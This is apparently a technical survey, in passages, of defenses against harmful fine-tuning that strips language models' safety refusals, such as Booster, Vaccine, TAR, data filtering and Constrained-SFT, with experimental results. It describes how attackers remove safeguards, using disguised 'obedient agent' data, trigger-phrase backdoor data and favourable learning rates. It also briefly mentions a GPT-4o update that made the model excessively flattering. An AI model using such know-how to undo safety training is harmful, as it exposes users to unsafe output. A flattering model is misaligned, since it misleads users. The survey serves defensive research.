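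These traps are awkward for a tuning service when a customer includes some harmful examples by accident, say a few dozen out of 1,000. If the trap is triggered, the customer gets a broken model. If it isn't, because the benign examples outweigh the harmful ones and keep repairing the damage, the model may still lose some of its refusals.

### What each method takes in and hands on

All seven methods update the model's weights, so applying them requires access to the weights and the ability to train the model. The methods differ in the data they need.

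| Method | Alignment dataset | Harmful dataset | General data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | Yes | No | No |
| RepNoise | Yes | Yes | No |
| TAR | Preference pairs, in the version that protects refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Booster | Yes | Yes | No |
| SDD | No, only the harmful requests | No | Good answers to unrelated questions |
| CTRAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SEAM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender may need surprisingly little harmful data, but using too little can apparently leave a model less safe than not hardening it. In the Booster experiments, 50 harmful examples gave a harmful score of 5.1 percent after tuning, about as good as the 4.0 percent from 5,000. With 20 examples the score was 54.0 percent, which is worse than the same researchers measured for ordinary alignment with no defense.

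Every method produces a single set of weights, the same size as before, which the next party can tune and serve in the usual way. The alignment run takes longer, though. On Llama-2-7B, ordinary alignment took 0.54 hours, Vaccine 1.06, Booster 1.86 and RepNoise 2.69. Tuning the model afterwards took 0.10 hours in every case.

### Results against customers who only upload data

The main Booster experiment imitates a hosted service. The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, using 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. They then tuned it on 1,000 examples, of which 10 percent were harmful and the rest came from SST2, a set of sentences that a model labels as positive or negative. They measured the harmful score on 1,000 unseen harmful instructions. The last two columns of the table come from variations with more harmful data or a larger upload.

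| Alignment method | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Harmful score with 20% harmful data | Harmful score with 2,500 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary supervised alignment | 33.7% | 93.1% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 32.1% | 93.0% | 55.5% | 73.1% |
| Vaccine | 28.3% | 93.7% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
| Booster | 8.3% | 93.2% | 25.5% | 50.9% |

At the default setting, Booster removed about three quarters of the harmful answers without reducing the customer's accuracy. On two other models, it lowered the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 percent (Gemma2-9B) and from 25.5 to 1.6 percent (Qwen2-7B). Using RepNoise instead raised Qwen2-7B's score to 33.9 percent.

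The results in the two right-hand columns are less encouraging. After tuning on 2,500 examples, the Booster model gave harmful answers to half of the harmful instructions, and Vaccine and RepNoise made almost no difference. Customers of a tuning service often have more examples than that. The researchers say harmful answers become more frequent as the share of harmful data rises, and they call this a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses.

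How well Booster works also depends on the type of task. On AlpacaEval, where customers teach the model to answer open-ended instructions, the model's harmful score was 36.7 percent with Booster and 40.7 percent with ordinary alignment. A method that intervenes in the tuning job lowered it to 14.3 percent. Booster did best on tasks with short, fixed answers, which are less like the long written answers in a harmful dataset.

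Even when the tuning data was clean, hardening still had one benefit, which was higher accuracy. After tuning on purely benign SST2 examples, a model with ordinary alignment reached only 81.5 percent accuracy, against 92.9 percent for one hardened with Booster. The researchers suspect that ordinary alignment had overfitted, so the model kept refusing harmless requests.

The defender had an advantage in the Booster experiment because the harmful examples used for hardening came from the same public collection as those in the customer's upload, though they were different examples. An uploader who writes a different kind of harmful data, or hides it as Qi and colleagues did with their obedient agent, would be a harder test. Small differences in the tables also deserve little weight. Setting either λ or α to zero turns Booster back into ordinary alignment, yet the paper's runs at those settings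 gave harmful scores of 27.0 and 31.8 percent, while the main table lists 33.7 percent for ordinary alignment. Booster's lead over ordinary alignment is far larger than these discrepancies, but RepNoise's lead is only 1.6 points.

The method is very sensitive to its settings. Values of λ from 5 to 20 gave harmful scores between 5 and 8 percent, but at 1 the method had almost no effect, and at 100 the score was 77.2 percent. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 8.3 to 72.4 percent. A developer would have to search for good values on its own model and simulate attacks to test them.

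These results come from 2024 and early 2025 tests on models that are now old. Booster and Vaccine are still the standard baselines, though, and Nguyen and colleagues compared their 2026 method, Antibody, with both.

Later work keeps the idea of perturbing the model during alignment and changes the direction of the perturbation. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, argue that the perturbations in earlier defenses often conflict with the harmful gradient in a way that helps the model pick up harmful features. Their remedy is to make the perturbation perpendicular to the harmful gradient. For a perturbation δ and a harmful gradient g, the standard way to do this is to subtract the part of δ that lies along g:

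$$\delta_{\perp} = \delta - \frac{\delta\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g$$

If δ is (3, 4) and g points along the first axis, removing the part of δ along g leaves (0, 4). OASIS also concentrates training on the layers that seem to matter most for safety, which it selects during training. It needs a harmful gradient, so the developer must have harmful examples as well as refusals. The result is again a single hardened model.

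Tang and colleagues tested OASIS on four models and three tasks: SST2, the news-sorting set AGNews and the school mathematics set GSM8K. They report a harmful score about 60 percent lower than competitive baselines, with stable performance on the customer's task. This reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 50 to 20 percent or from 5 to 2 percent, and only the second would leave a model that most vendors would be happy to serve.

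In a newer test, published in September 2026, Akram and colleagues evaluated a hybrid that applies Vaccine's shift and Booster's simulated step in the same update. They aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusals, used 1,000 harmful examples for the simulated step, and then tuned the model on 500 examples, all harmful. They gave each tuned model ten harmful prompts and scored the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives safer text lower scores.

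| Alignment method | Moderation score after tuning | Refusals before tuning | Refusals after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | 0.315 | 100% | 20% |
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 100% | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 100% | 50% |

Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which Vaccine's shift makes the content milder and Booster's step preserves explicit refusals. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. With ten prompts, the difference between 20 and 50 percent is three answers, and a second run of the same hybrid kept 40 percent of its refusals instead of 20. They had no undefended model for comparison, and they could not measure fine-tune accuracy because the upload contained no customer task. The upload was also entirely harmful, which is the kind a vendor's filter has the best chance of catching.

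The Booster half of the comparison is also open to doubt because Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001, where the original paper used 5. In the original experiments, even a λ of 0.1 only lowered the harmful score to 25.6 percent, from 27.0 percent with the term switched off. The λ values aren't exactly comparable because the two teams used different training lengths and learning rates, but the "Booster alone" model may have been close to a model with ordinary alignment.

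The Booster paper had already tested Booster combined with Vaccine at its own settings, using only 500 refusals for alignment. Averaged over five upload sizes, the harmful score was 62.1 percent for Vaccine, 45.1 percent for Booster and 41.2 percent for the combination, which had slightly lower accuracy. With 5,000 refusals, Booster alone averaged 23.3 percent. On that evidence, a developer with a small alignment dataset would gain more from collecting more refusals than from adding a second defense.

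## Whether hardening needs the original alignment run

Alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine and Booster change the alignment run, which only the developer conducts. Most of the researchers who designed these methods had no access to a developer's alignment run, so lacking that access may not prevent a company from using them on someone else's released model.

### Starting checkpoints

Huang and colleagues' table lists eleven alignment-stage defenses and the kind of model each started from in its experiments. Three of them, RepNoise, TAR and RSN-Tune, started from a model that already had safety alignment. RSN-Tune trains only the safety-related weights that the model doesn't also need for general ability. TAR started from a chat model that Meta had already aligned and released.

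The other eight, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, started from a model without alignment. Their support for the common reading may be weaker than it looks, because the "alignment run" in such experiments is often a small supervised run by the researchers themselves. For the survey's own measurements, Huang and colleagues trained the Llama-2-7B base checkpoint on 1,000 examples from BeaverTails, using LoRA for 50 epochs, by which point the loss was almost zero. The Booster team used 5,000 refusals, and its ordinary alignment took about half an hour.

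Huang and colleagues say they chose the base checkpoint because they wanted to track the alignment loss, which required doing the alignment themselves with data they had. Their choice doesn't show that the defenses fail on a chat model.

Anyone with a base checkpoint, a public dataset and a suitable GPU can repeat a run like this, but the results are harder to apply to a production model. A model trained on 1,000 refusals straight after pre-training has learned to refuse but not to hold a conversation. A developer's alignment run covers far more than refusals and usually has several rounds, so the developer would have to decide when to harden the model. If it did so early, the later rounds of fine-tuning could erode the protection. If it waited until the end, it would start from a finished chat model, as an outsider would, but it could mix in its own alignment data to preserve what the model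 had learned.

An open-weight host would rather harden the chat version of a model than start from the base checkpoint, which it would have to teach everything the chat version can already do. The hardening objectives allow this, since each is a loss that a trainer can compute from any set of weights and some example data. Someone would still have to test whether the hardened model is any good.

Two teams have tried hardening models outside the original alignment run. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to each of four released chat models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied seven defenses to two chat models and one base checkpoint in *TamperBench*, a toolkit that grew out of SafeTuneBed. Together they covered six of the eight methods that Huang and colleagues list as starting without alignment.

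| Defense | Start recorded in the survey | Released chat models that later teams hardened with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | No alignment | Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Zephyr |
| VAA | No alignment | Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Zephyr |
| CTRAP | No alignment | Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Zephyr |
| Booster | No alignment | Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3, Zephyr |
| T-Vaccine (Vaccine on selected layers) | No alignment | Llama-3, Qwen3 |
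| CTRL (refusals mixed with curated general answers) | No alignment | Llama-3, Qwen3 |

So the original alignment run isn't a technical requirement for these methods. The remaining questions are how much protection they give an outsider who uses them, and against which attackers.

### Six defenses on four chat models

Zloczower and colleagues used materials that any host could obtain. They downloaded the chat models and used the original code for the defenses where it was available. They took harmful requests from BeaverTails, had GPT-4o-mini write the refusals, and kept this data separate from the attack data. For four of the defenses, they tried several configurations and kept one that combined low harmfulness with good general ability. For Booster and CTRAP, they used the last training checkpoint.

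Besides Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, Zloczower and colleagues tested two other methods. One is an unlearning method that trains a model to stop giving certain answers, even when its weights shift slightly. Its inventors used it to remove knowledge of biology, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to remove harmful answers.

The other is VAA, or Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, a method from 2025. It rests on the idea that harmful tuning makes a model forget some refusals sooner than others. The defender first tunes a trial copy on harmful data and notes which refusals it forgets. This divides the alignment dataset into a vulnerable group and a more robust one. In outline, the defender then solves

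$$\min_{w}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, f_g(w + \delta_g)$$

Here f_g is the alignment loss on group g, δ_g is a small change to the model's weights that raises this loss, and the q_g are shares that add up to 1. Suppose the loss is 0.9 on the vulnerable group and 0.3 on the other. The weighted sum is 0.6 with equal shares and 0.9 if the vulnerable group has a share of 1, so the maximization favors that group. In practice, training draws more examples from whichever group the model does worse on.

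The attack consisted of three epochs of LoRA training on 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight, for a total of 3,375 updates. The three peak learning rates were 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001. The researchers ran the same attack on each undefended chat model for comparison.

At 21 points during each run, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. A judge model called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to someone making the request. The researchers also measured capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

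Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. In most of them, the rise began within the first epoch and took about as much training as it did in the undefended model. Many of the defenses therefore did little to slow it.

The average hides some large differences, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability before | Capability after |
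| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | No higher than 0.069 at any point | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and better at the test questions. CTRAP should have made the model collapse, but the model lost only 0.073 of its capability while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, a trade-off an attacker would probably accept. VAA on Qwen3 did better in this respect, because the attacked model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, roughly the same as guessing among four options.

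VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the general failure, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 at all three learning rates. But the hardened model scored 0.425 on capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr model, so a host that offered it would be giving customers a much weaker model. VAA didn't keep harmfulness low on Qwen3, and Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether the Zephyr model would have resisted harmful fine-tuning beyond three epochs.

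They ran each combination with only one random seed, so small differences between defenses mean little. All the attacks used the same dataset, and none of the six defenses works by removing harmful information from the model's activations, as RepNoise does. Another weakness is that they used the same capability questions to choose the configurations of four defenses and to report the results.

### The attacker's choice of settings

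There was already reason to distrust results from a single set of attack settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, they overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data. Both defenses start from aligned models, so an aligned starting point hadn't been enough to make them reliable.

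Whether a defense appears to work can depend on the learning rate alone. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology and measured how many steps they took to answer 60 percent of a set of test questions correctly. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the model protected with TAR was still at 31 percent after 510 steps, while an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B passed 60 percent in about 93. At 0.00003, the TAR model passed 60 percent in about 66 steps and the unprotected one in 10.

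Someone with the weights would simply choose the higher rate. A host could hold its customers to the lower one, which makes TAR look more useful on a hosted service than on a downloaded model. (The experiment measured knowledge of biology, not refusals, so this is only suggestive.)

TamperBench deals with the problem by searching for the attacker's best settings. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could select models that agree to everything but are no longer capable of helping. Full fine-tuning without the limit cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

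In tests of nine attacks on 21 models, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The models included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose weights the defenses' developers had released. The released TAR model reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary chat model.

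The team then applied seven defenses itself, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster, SDD and two other methods, the average harmfulness score over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models, one of which was a base checkpoint. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. A host that copied the published settings onto a new model could therefore make it much less capable while adding very little protection.

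### A test closer to a hosted customer

Zloczower and colleagues simulated an attacker who has the weights. A customer of a hosted service usually can't choose to train for three epochs at a high learning rate, and a filter would have a good chance of catching an upload of 9,000 openly harmful examples. The experiment's early checkpoints don't show what a short hosted job would do either. The learning rate was still rising during the first 337 updates, so the model had changed less by then than it would have in a job designed to be short.

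One part of TamperBench comes closer. Hossain and colleagues noted that several of the defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so they also tested Booster and a version of TAR against an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. In batches of eight, 64 steps would cover 512 examples, about ten of them harmful, which a customer who hadn't checked the data could plausibly upload.

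They first searched for the strongest attack within these limits, then for the defense settings that best resisted it, and then let the attacker search again against the hardened model. With tuned settings, Booster reduced the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, a released chat model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base checkpoint. The TAR version reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration still ended at 0.82 or higher.

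The Qwen3 result is the best evidence here that an outsider can usefully harden a chat model for a hosted service. It also suggests that Booster doesn't need to start from a base checkpoint, although the two checkpoints come from different model families and may differ for other reasons. But a single result is weak support for building a service. The attacker could also try many training settings that a host would normally fix, which made the test harder on the defense than a real hosted service would be. But the defender had tuned its settings against the same type of attack, which made the test easier.

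Tuning the defense also reduced the accuracy lost by applying it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 with tuned ones. A host would have to repeat the search for settings for each model it offered, since those that suit one model may not suit another.

Hardening may also help customers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. One of the hardened models released by their methods' inventors was made with CRL, which separates a model's activations on harmful and harmless text. After tuning on benign data, its average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended chat model. CRL gave almost no protection against malicious attacks, but the hardened model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about the same as the original's, so a host would lose little accuracy by using it.

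### LoX: arithmetic on two checkpoints

Some hardening doesn't require any training. LoX (low-rank extrapolation), a 2025 method, amplifies the change that alignment made to a model's weights. Zloczower and colleagues include it in their survey of fifteen defenses, though not among the six they tested.

For each weight matrix, the defender subtracts the base checkpoint from the aligned one:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

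A singular value decomposition then splits this difference into separate directions of change and ranks them by size. The defender keeps the k largest, written (ΔW)ₖ, and adds a multiple of them to the aligned weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,(\Delta W)_k$$

Suppose alignment changed a small matrix in only two directions, by 3 in one and 0.2 in the other. With k set to 1 and α to 0.5, LoX adds 1.5 to the larger change, bringing it to 4.5, and leaves the smaller one at 0.2. This is meant to move the model deeper into a region where its refusals survive small changes to the weights, so that later tuning must change the weights more to remove them.

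The method requires both checkpoints, but not the alignment data or any involvement in the alignment run. Anyone can apply it to a model if the developer has released both the base and chat versions, but outsiders can't compute the difference between them if only the chat version is public.

A developer may still be able to apply LoX better. The difference between a public base model and its chat version includes everything the developer taught in between, such as how to follow instructions and format answers. LoX would strengthen the largest of these changes whether or not they relate to safety. A developer that had saved its weights just before and just after safety training could isolate the change due to safety training more precisely.

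### Filtering the pre-training data

One defense does require the developer, but it is applied well before the alignment run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data so that the model would never learn it. Refusal training leaves such knowledge in the weights, where further tuning can bring it back out, whereas an attacker would have to teach it to a model trained on the filtered data.

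The team filtered the pre-training documents by first using a list of key terms to flag those that might contain dangerous material, then having a small language model judge the flagged ones. More than 91 percent of the documents were not flagged, which kept filtering to less than 1 percent of the computation for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage.

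They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and one with the original data. Filtering had no noticeable effect on abilities unrelated to biology.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses the team applied after pre-training. Harmless tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text.

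O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone with those resources could run a few thousand more steps. They think suitable data would be harder to get than compute. Their data was part of WMDP, a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 in total to make.

Rosati and colleagues got a less favorable result when they tested the strictly filtered model. At a learning rate of 0.00003, its score on their biology questions rose from 41 to 62 percent in about 126 steps. That was more steps than for any other existing protection they tested at that rate, but far fewer than 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and removed questions that a model could answer by guessing from the options. These differences make the two results hard to compare and may not fully explain the gap.

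O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a relevant passage. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A vendor of a closed model could use this ability to its advantage by giving only trusted customers access to a database of the filtered-out material.

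Data filtering is a poor fit for harmful behavior that doesn't depend on specialized knowledge. A model needs technical facts to help with a biological weapon, but very few to write abuse or agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text, and found they weren't consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning. Filtering can therefore supplement refusal training but not replace it.

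Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one form of filtering ineffective. It suggests the filter's details may matter, but developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had no chat training, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

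A host can't apply this defense to a model it has downloaded. It could run the filter (which took a day and a half on 80 GPUs), but it would then have to pre-train a new model on the remaining data.

### Who has to use the hardened copy

If a host downloads Llama-3.1, hardens it and uses the hardened copy for all its tuning jobs, customers who upload datasets have to train that copy, and the host decides how long the training lasts. The host can therefore enforce the defense on its own service even though Meta did the alignment run.

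An attacker can avoid this defense by downloading Meta's original model, just as they can avoid refusals mixed into a customer's data. They may not have to train anything, either. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and that there is no reliable way to stop anyone from using copies already in circulation.

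The developer has an advantage over a host only before the first release, when it can make the hardened copy the only one. If Meta had hardened Llama-3.1 before publishing it, there would have been no undefended copy to download. Once the original is public, people could avoid a hardened update from Meta as easily as one from a host. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models on this point. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. The developer would still have this advantage if it hardened the model after the alignment run but before release.

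That chance is useful only to the extent that the hardening works. The attacker would have to train the defended model, and in experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, more training nearly always made such a model more harmful. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit for a broad class of methods that slow harmful training. An attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed by adding layers, and the resources needed grow in proportion to the size of the model.

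Pre-training filters have an advantage because an attacker can't get the missing knowledge back by downloading an earlier version of the model, provided the developer never released an unfiltered one. The attacker has to find the material and then either train the model on it or put it in the prompt.

A vendor that keeps its weights private can harden the finished chat model, make every customer start from the hardened version and limit the number of training steps. The weakened attack in TamperBench is closer to this situation than three epochs of training on 9,000 harmful examples, and hardening did best against that weakened attack.

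## Defenses that run inside the customer's tuning job

Hardening worked best in tests where the attacker could train for only a few steps, and the operator of a tuning service can impose that limit. The operator also sees the customer's examples, runs the training code and has a copy of the aligned model, so it can defend the model during training.

At its simplest, each step of a tuning job is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t;\ B_t)$$

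where B is a batch of the customer's examples, L is the loss on that batch and η is the learning rate. An operator can change which examples enter the batch and how much each one counts. It can also add terms to the loss, or alter the gradient before it moves the weights. (Prompt-based defenses, which also need the server to act later, count as tuning-stage methods too.)

### Filtering the upload

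A moderation filter is a classifier that checks every uploaded example and removes the ones it labels harmful. In their survey, Huang and colleagues found that one moderation model missed 7.71 percent of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64 percent of benign ones.

Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful.

| | Uploaded | Removed | Left for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
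| Harmful | 500 | 461 | 39 |
| Benign | 9,500 | 346 | 9,154 |
| Total | 10,000 | 807 | 9,193 |

The harmful share falls from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent, but 43 percent of the removed examples are harmless ones that the customer paid to include. A company that trains a model to answer questions about medicines or fraud would probably lose more harmless examples than average, because they look more like harmful ones.

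These rates are for an older moderation model, released with the BeaverTails dataset in 2023. Operators can now use newer ones such as Llama-Guard-3-8B, but error rates depend on the data as well as the classifier, so an operator would have to test its filter on its own customers' uploads. With both rates halved, the filter in the example would let 19 harmful examples through and remove 173 benign ones. Disguised data can also pass even a filter that does well on ordinary examples.

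The effect of the missed examples depends on how many benign examples dilute them. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter on uploads of 5,000 examples. When 10 percent of the upload was harmful, filtering lowered the harmful score after tuning from 46.2 to 35.0 percent, close to the score measured elsewhere in the paper for clean data. When 80 percent was harmful, filtering lowered the score only from 45.4 to 43.2 percent. At the error rates above, about 308 of the 4,000 harmful examples in the second upload would get through and make up nearly a quarter of the remaining training data.

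### Weighting examples instead of deleting them

A filter decides once, before training, whether to keep an example. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose a method that keeps every example but adjusts its influence as training goes on. They call it the Bayesian Data Scheduler, or BDS. In outline, it trains the model on

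$$f(w) + \sum_i \sigma_i\,\ell_i(w), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here f(w) is the alignment loss on a set of refusals, ℓᵢ is the loss on the customer's example i, and sᵢ is a score for how safe that example seems. The formula on the right turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. After each update to the model, BDS moves every score in proportion to

$$-\,\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k\,\ell_k\Big)$$

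An example's weight falls if its loss is above the weighted average and rises if its loss is below. Suppose three examples have equal weights and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0. The average is 1.4, so the scores of the first two rise and the score of the third falls. Harmful answers tend to have higher losses because the model is learning refusals at the same time.

The method is Bayesian because it treats the scores as unknown quantities and estimates their probable values from the customer's data and the refusals together. It also adds a little random noise to each update, so the result is a sample from that range of probable values. The comparison with the average is essential. When Hu and colleagues used the scores directly as weights, every score fell, for benign and harmful examples alike, which in effect discarded the uploaded data.

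BDS was tested in the same set-up as the main Booster experiment, with an alignment dataset of 1,000 refusals. With 10 percent harmful data, the harmful score was 1.2 percent for BDS, 8.3 percent for Booster and 33.7 percent for no defense. With 90 percent harmful data, BDS scored 1.5 percent and Booster 75.9 percent, and the BDS model still reached 92.9 percent accuracy on the customer's task. Cutting the alignment dataset to 100 refusals raised the harmful score for BDS only to 1.7 percent.

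Unlike Booster, BDS can respond to the customer's actual examples, as can any method that runs inside the tuning job. Hu and colleagues also report harmful scores of around 1 percent against data from other sources and against the "obedient agent" examples that no filter caught in 2023. These results are impressive, but Hu and colleagues were testing their own method.

BDS may also reduce the weight of benign examples that have a high loss because they are difficult or unusual. Accuracy didn't fall in the tests. On school mathematics (GSM8K), it was 18.3 percent with BDS and 15.2 percent without a defense, but accuracy this low makes the benchmark a poor test of whether the model learned the hard problems.

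A service with many customers may not want to estimate scores from scratch for each job. For this case, the team trained a small 125-million-parameter language model to read an example and output its score. After training on SST2, it could score AGNews examples without further training, and the harmful score on that job was 2.8 percent.

### Adding refusals to the loss: SafeInstr and Lisa

SafeInstr (2023), the earliest defense for language models at this stage in the survey, mixes refusals into the customer's data. It needs no change to the training code, but a fixed number of refusals protects less as the harmful data grows. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it by tuning Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 customer examples and 100 safety examples. The harmful score rose from 3.1 percent with 5 percent harmful data to 37.5 percent with 25 percent. An operator can add more refusals to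 compensate, but it doesn't know how many it needs, and the extra examples lengthen every job.

Lisa trains on the two datasets in turn instead of mixing them. Let f(w) again be the alignment loss and L_cust(w) the loss on the customer's data. Each cycle has a refusal phase and a customer phase, which approximately solve these two problems in turn:

$$\text{refusals:}\quad \min_w\ f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - c\|^2$$

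$$\text{customer data:}\quad \min_w\ L_{\text{cust}}(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|w - a\|^2$$

The model first trains on refusals for a fixed number of steps, starting from c, the weights at the end of the previous cycle. It then trains on the customer's data, starting from a, the weights at the end of the refusal phase. The squared distance in each line is a proximal term, a penalty for moving far from where that phase began. A larger ρ strengthens the penalty.

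Huang and colleagues added the penalty because alternating alone worked poorly when they tried to save computation. With no refusal steps, the harmful score was 51.6 percent. Splitting each 1,000 steps evenly between the two datasets reduced it to 46.0 percent, but using only 100 of them for refusals left it at 48.4 percent. The longer phase on customer data pulled the weights too far from where the refusal phase had left them. With the penalty and the same 100 refusal steps, the score was about 40 percent, and accuracy on the customer's task hardly changed.

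Lisa's harmful score of 40 percent is high largely because the model in this experiment was unsafe to begin with. When the researchers used all 1,000 steps for refusals and none for customer data, the score was still 33.8 percent. Lisa therefore prevented roughly two thirds of the damage that the tuning job would have done, and no method that holds a model near its starting point could have done much better.

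The proximal term can't replace the refusals. Using the term without them lowered the average harmful score over five different uploads from Lisa's 39.6 percent to 32.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 94.8 to 87.0 percent because the model learned less of the customer's task. Lisa combines well with hardening. Starting from a model hardened with Vaccine reduced Lisa's average harmful score to 32.9 percent, with accuracy of 94.0 percent.

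Like SafeInstr, Lisa also does poorly on heavily poisoned uploads. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Lisa's harmful score rose from 13.1 percent with 5 percent harmful data to 44.5 percent with 25 percent, and it was worse than SafeInstr's at both levels.

### Holding the opening words in place: Constrained-SFT

When an aligned model refuses, the first few tokens of its answer ("I cannot") largely determine the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) examined harmful tuning token by token and found that it changes the model's probabilities most at these opening positions. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after six updates.

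Their defense, Constrained-SFT, replaces the usual loss with

$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

averaged over the customer's examples. Here x is the prompt, yₜ is token t of the target answer and y₍<t₎ the tokens before it. The two πs are the probabilities that the tuned and aligned models give to that token. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds position t.

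The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Constrained-SFT uses the ordinary gradient for each token but multiplies it by

$$\frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where rₜ is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the aligned model's. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 1, the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Suppose tuning has made a token ten times more likely than it was. With β at 2, the multiplier is about 0.02, and the model almost stops learning that token. With β at 0.1 it is 0.89, so learning continues nearly as before. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

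| Tuning data (Llama-2-7B-Chat) | Harmful requests answered, ordinary tuning | Harmful requests answered, Constrained-SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful only after a trigger phrase, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Samsum (summaries of conversations) | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The method doesn't have to recognize harmful data, which explains why it also worked against the harmless-looking examples in the second row. The constraint slightly reduces performance for honest customers. It lowered the quality score on Samsum from 51.7 to 50.1 and accuracy on GSM8K from 41.7 percent to 37.4 percent. It didn't reduce the performance of a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, on either task.

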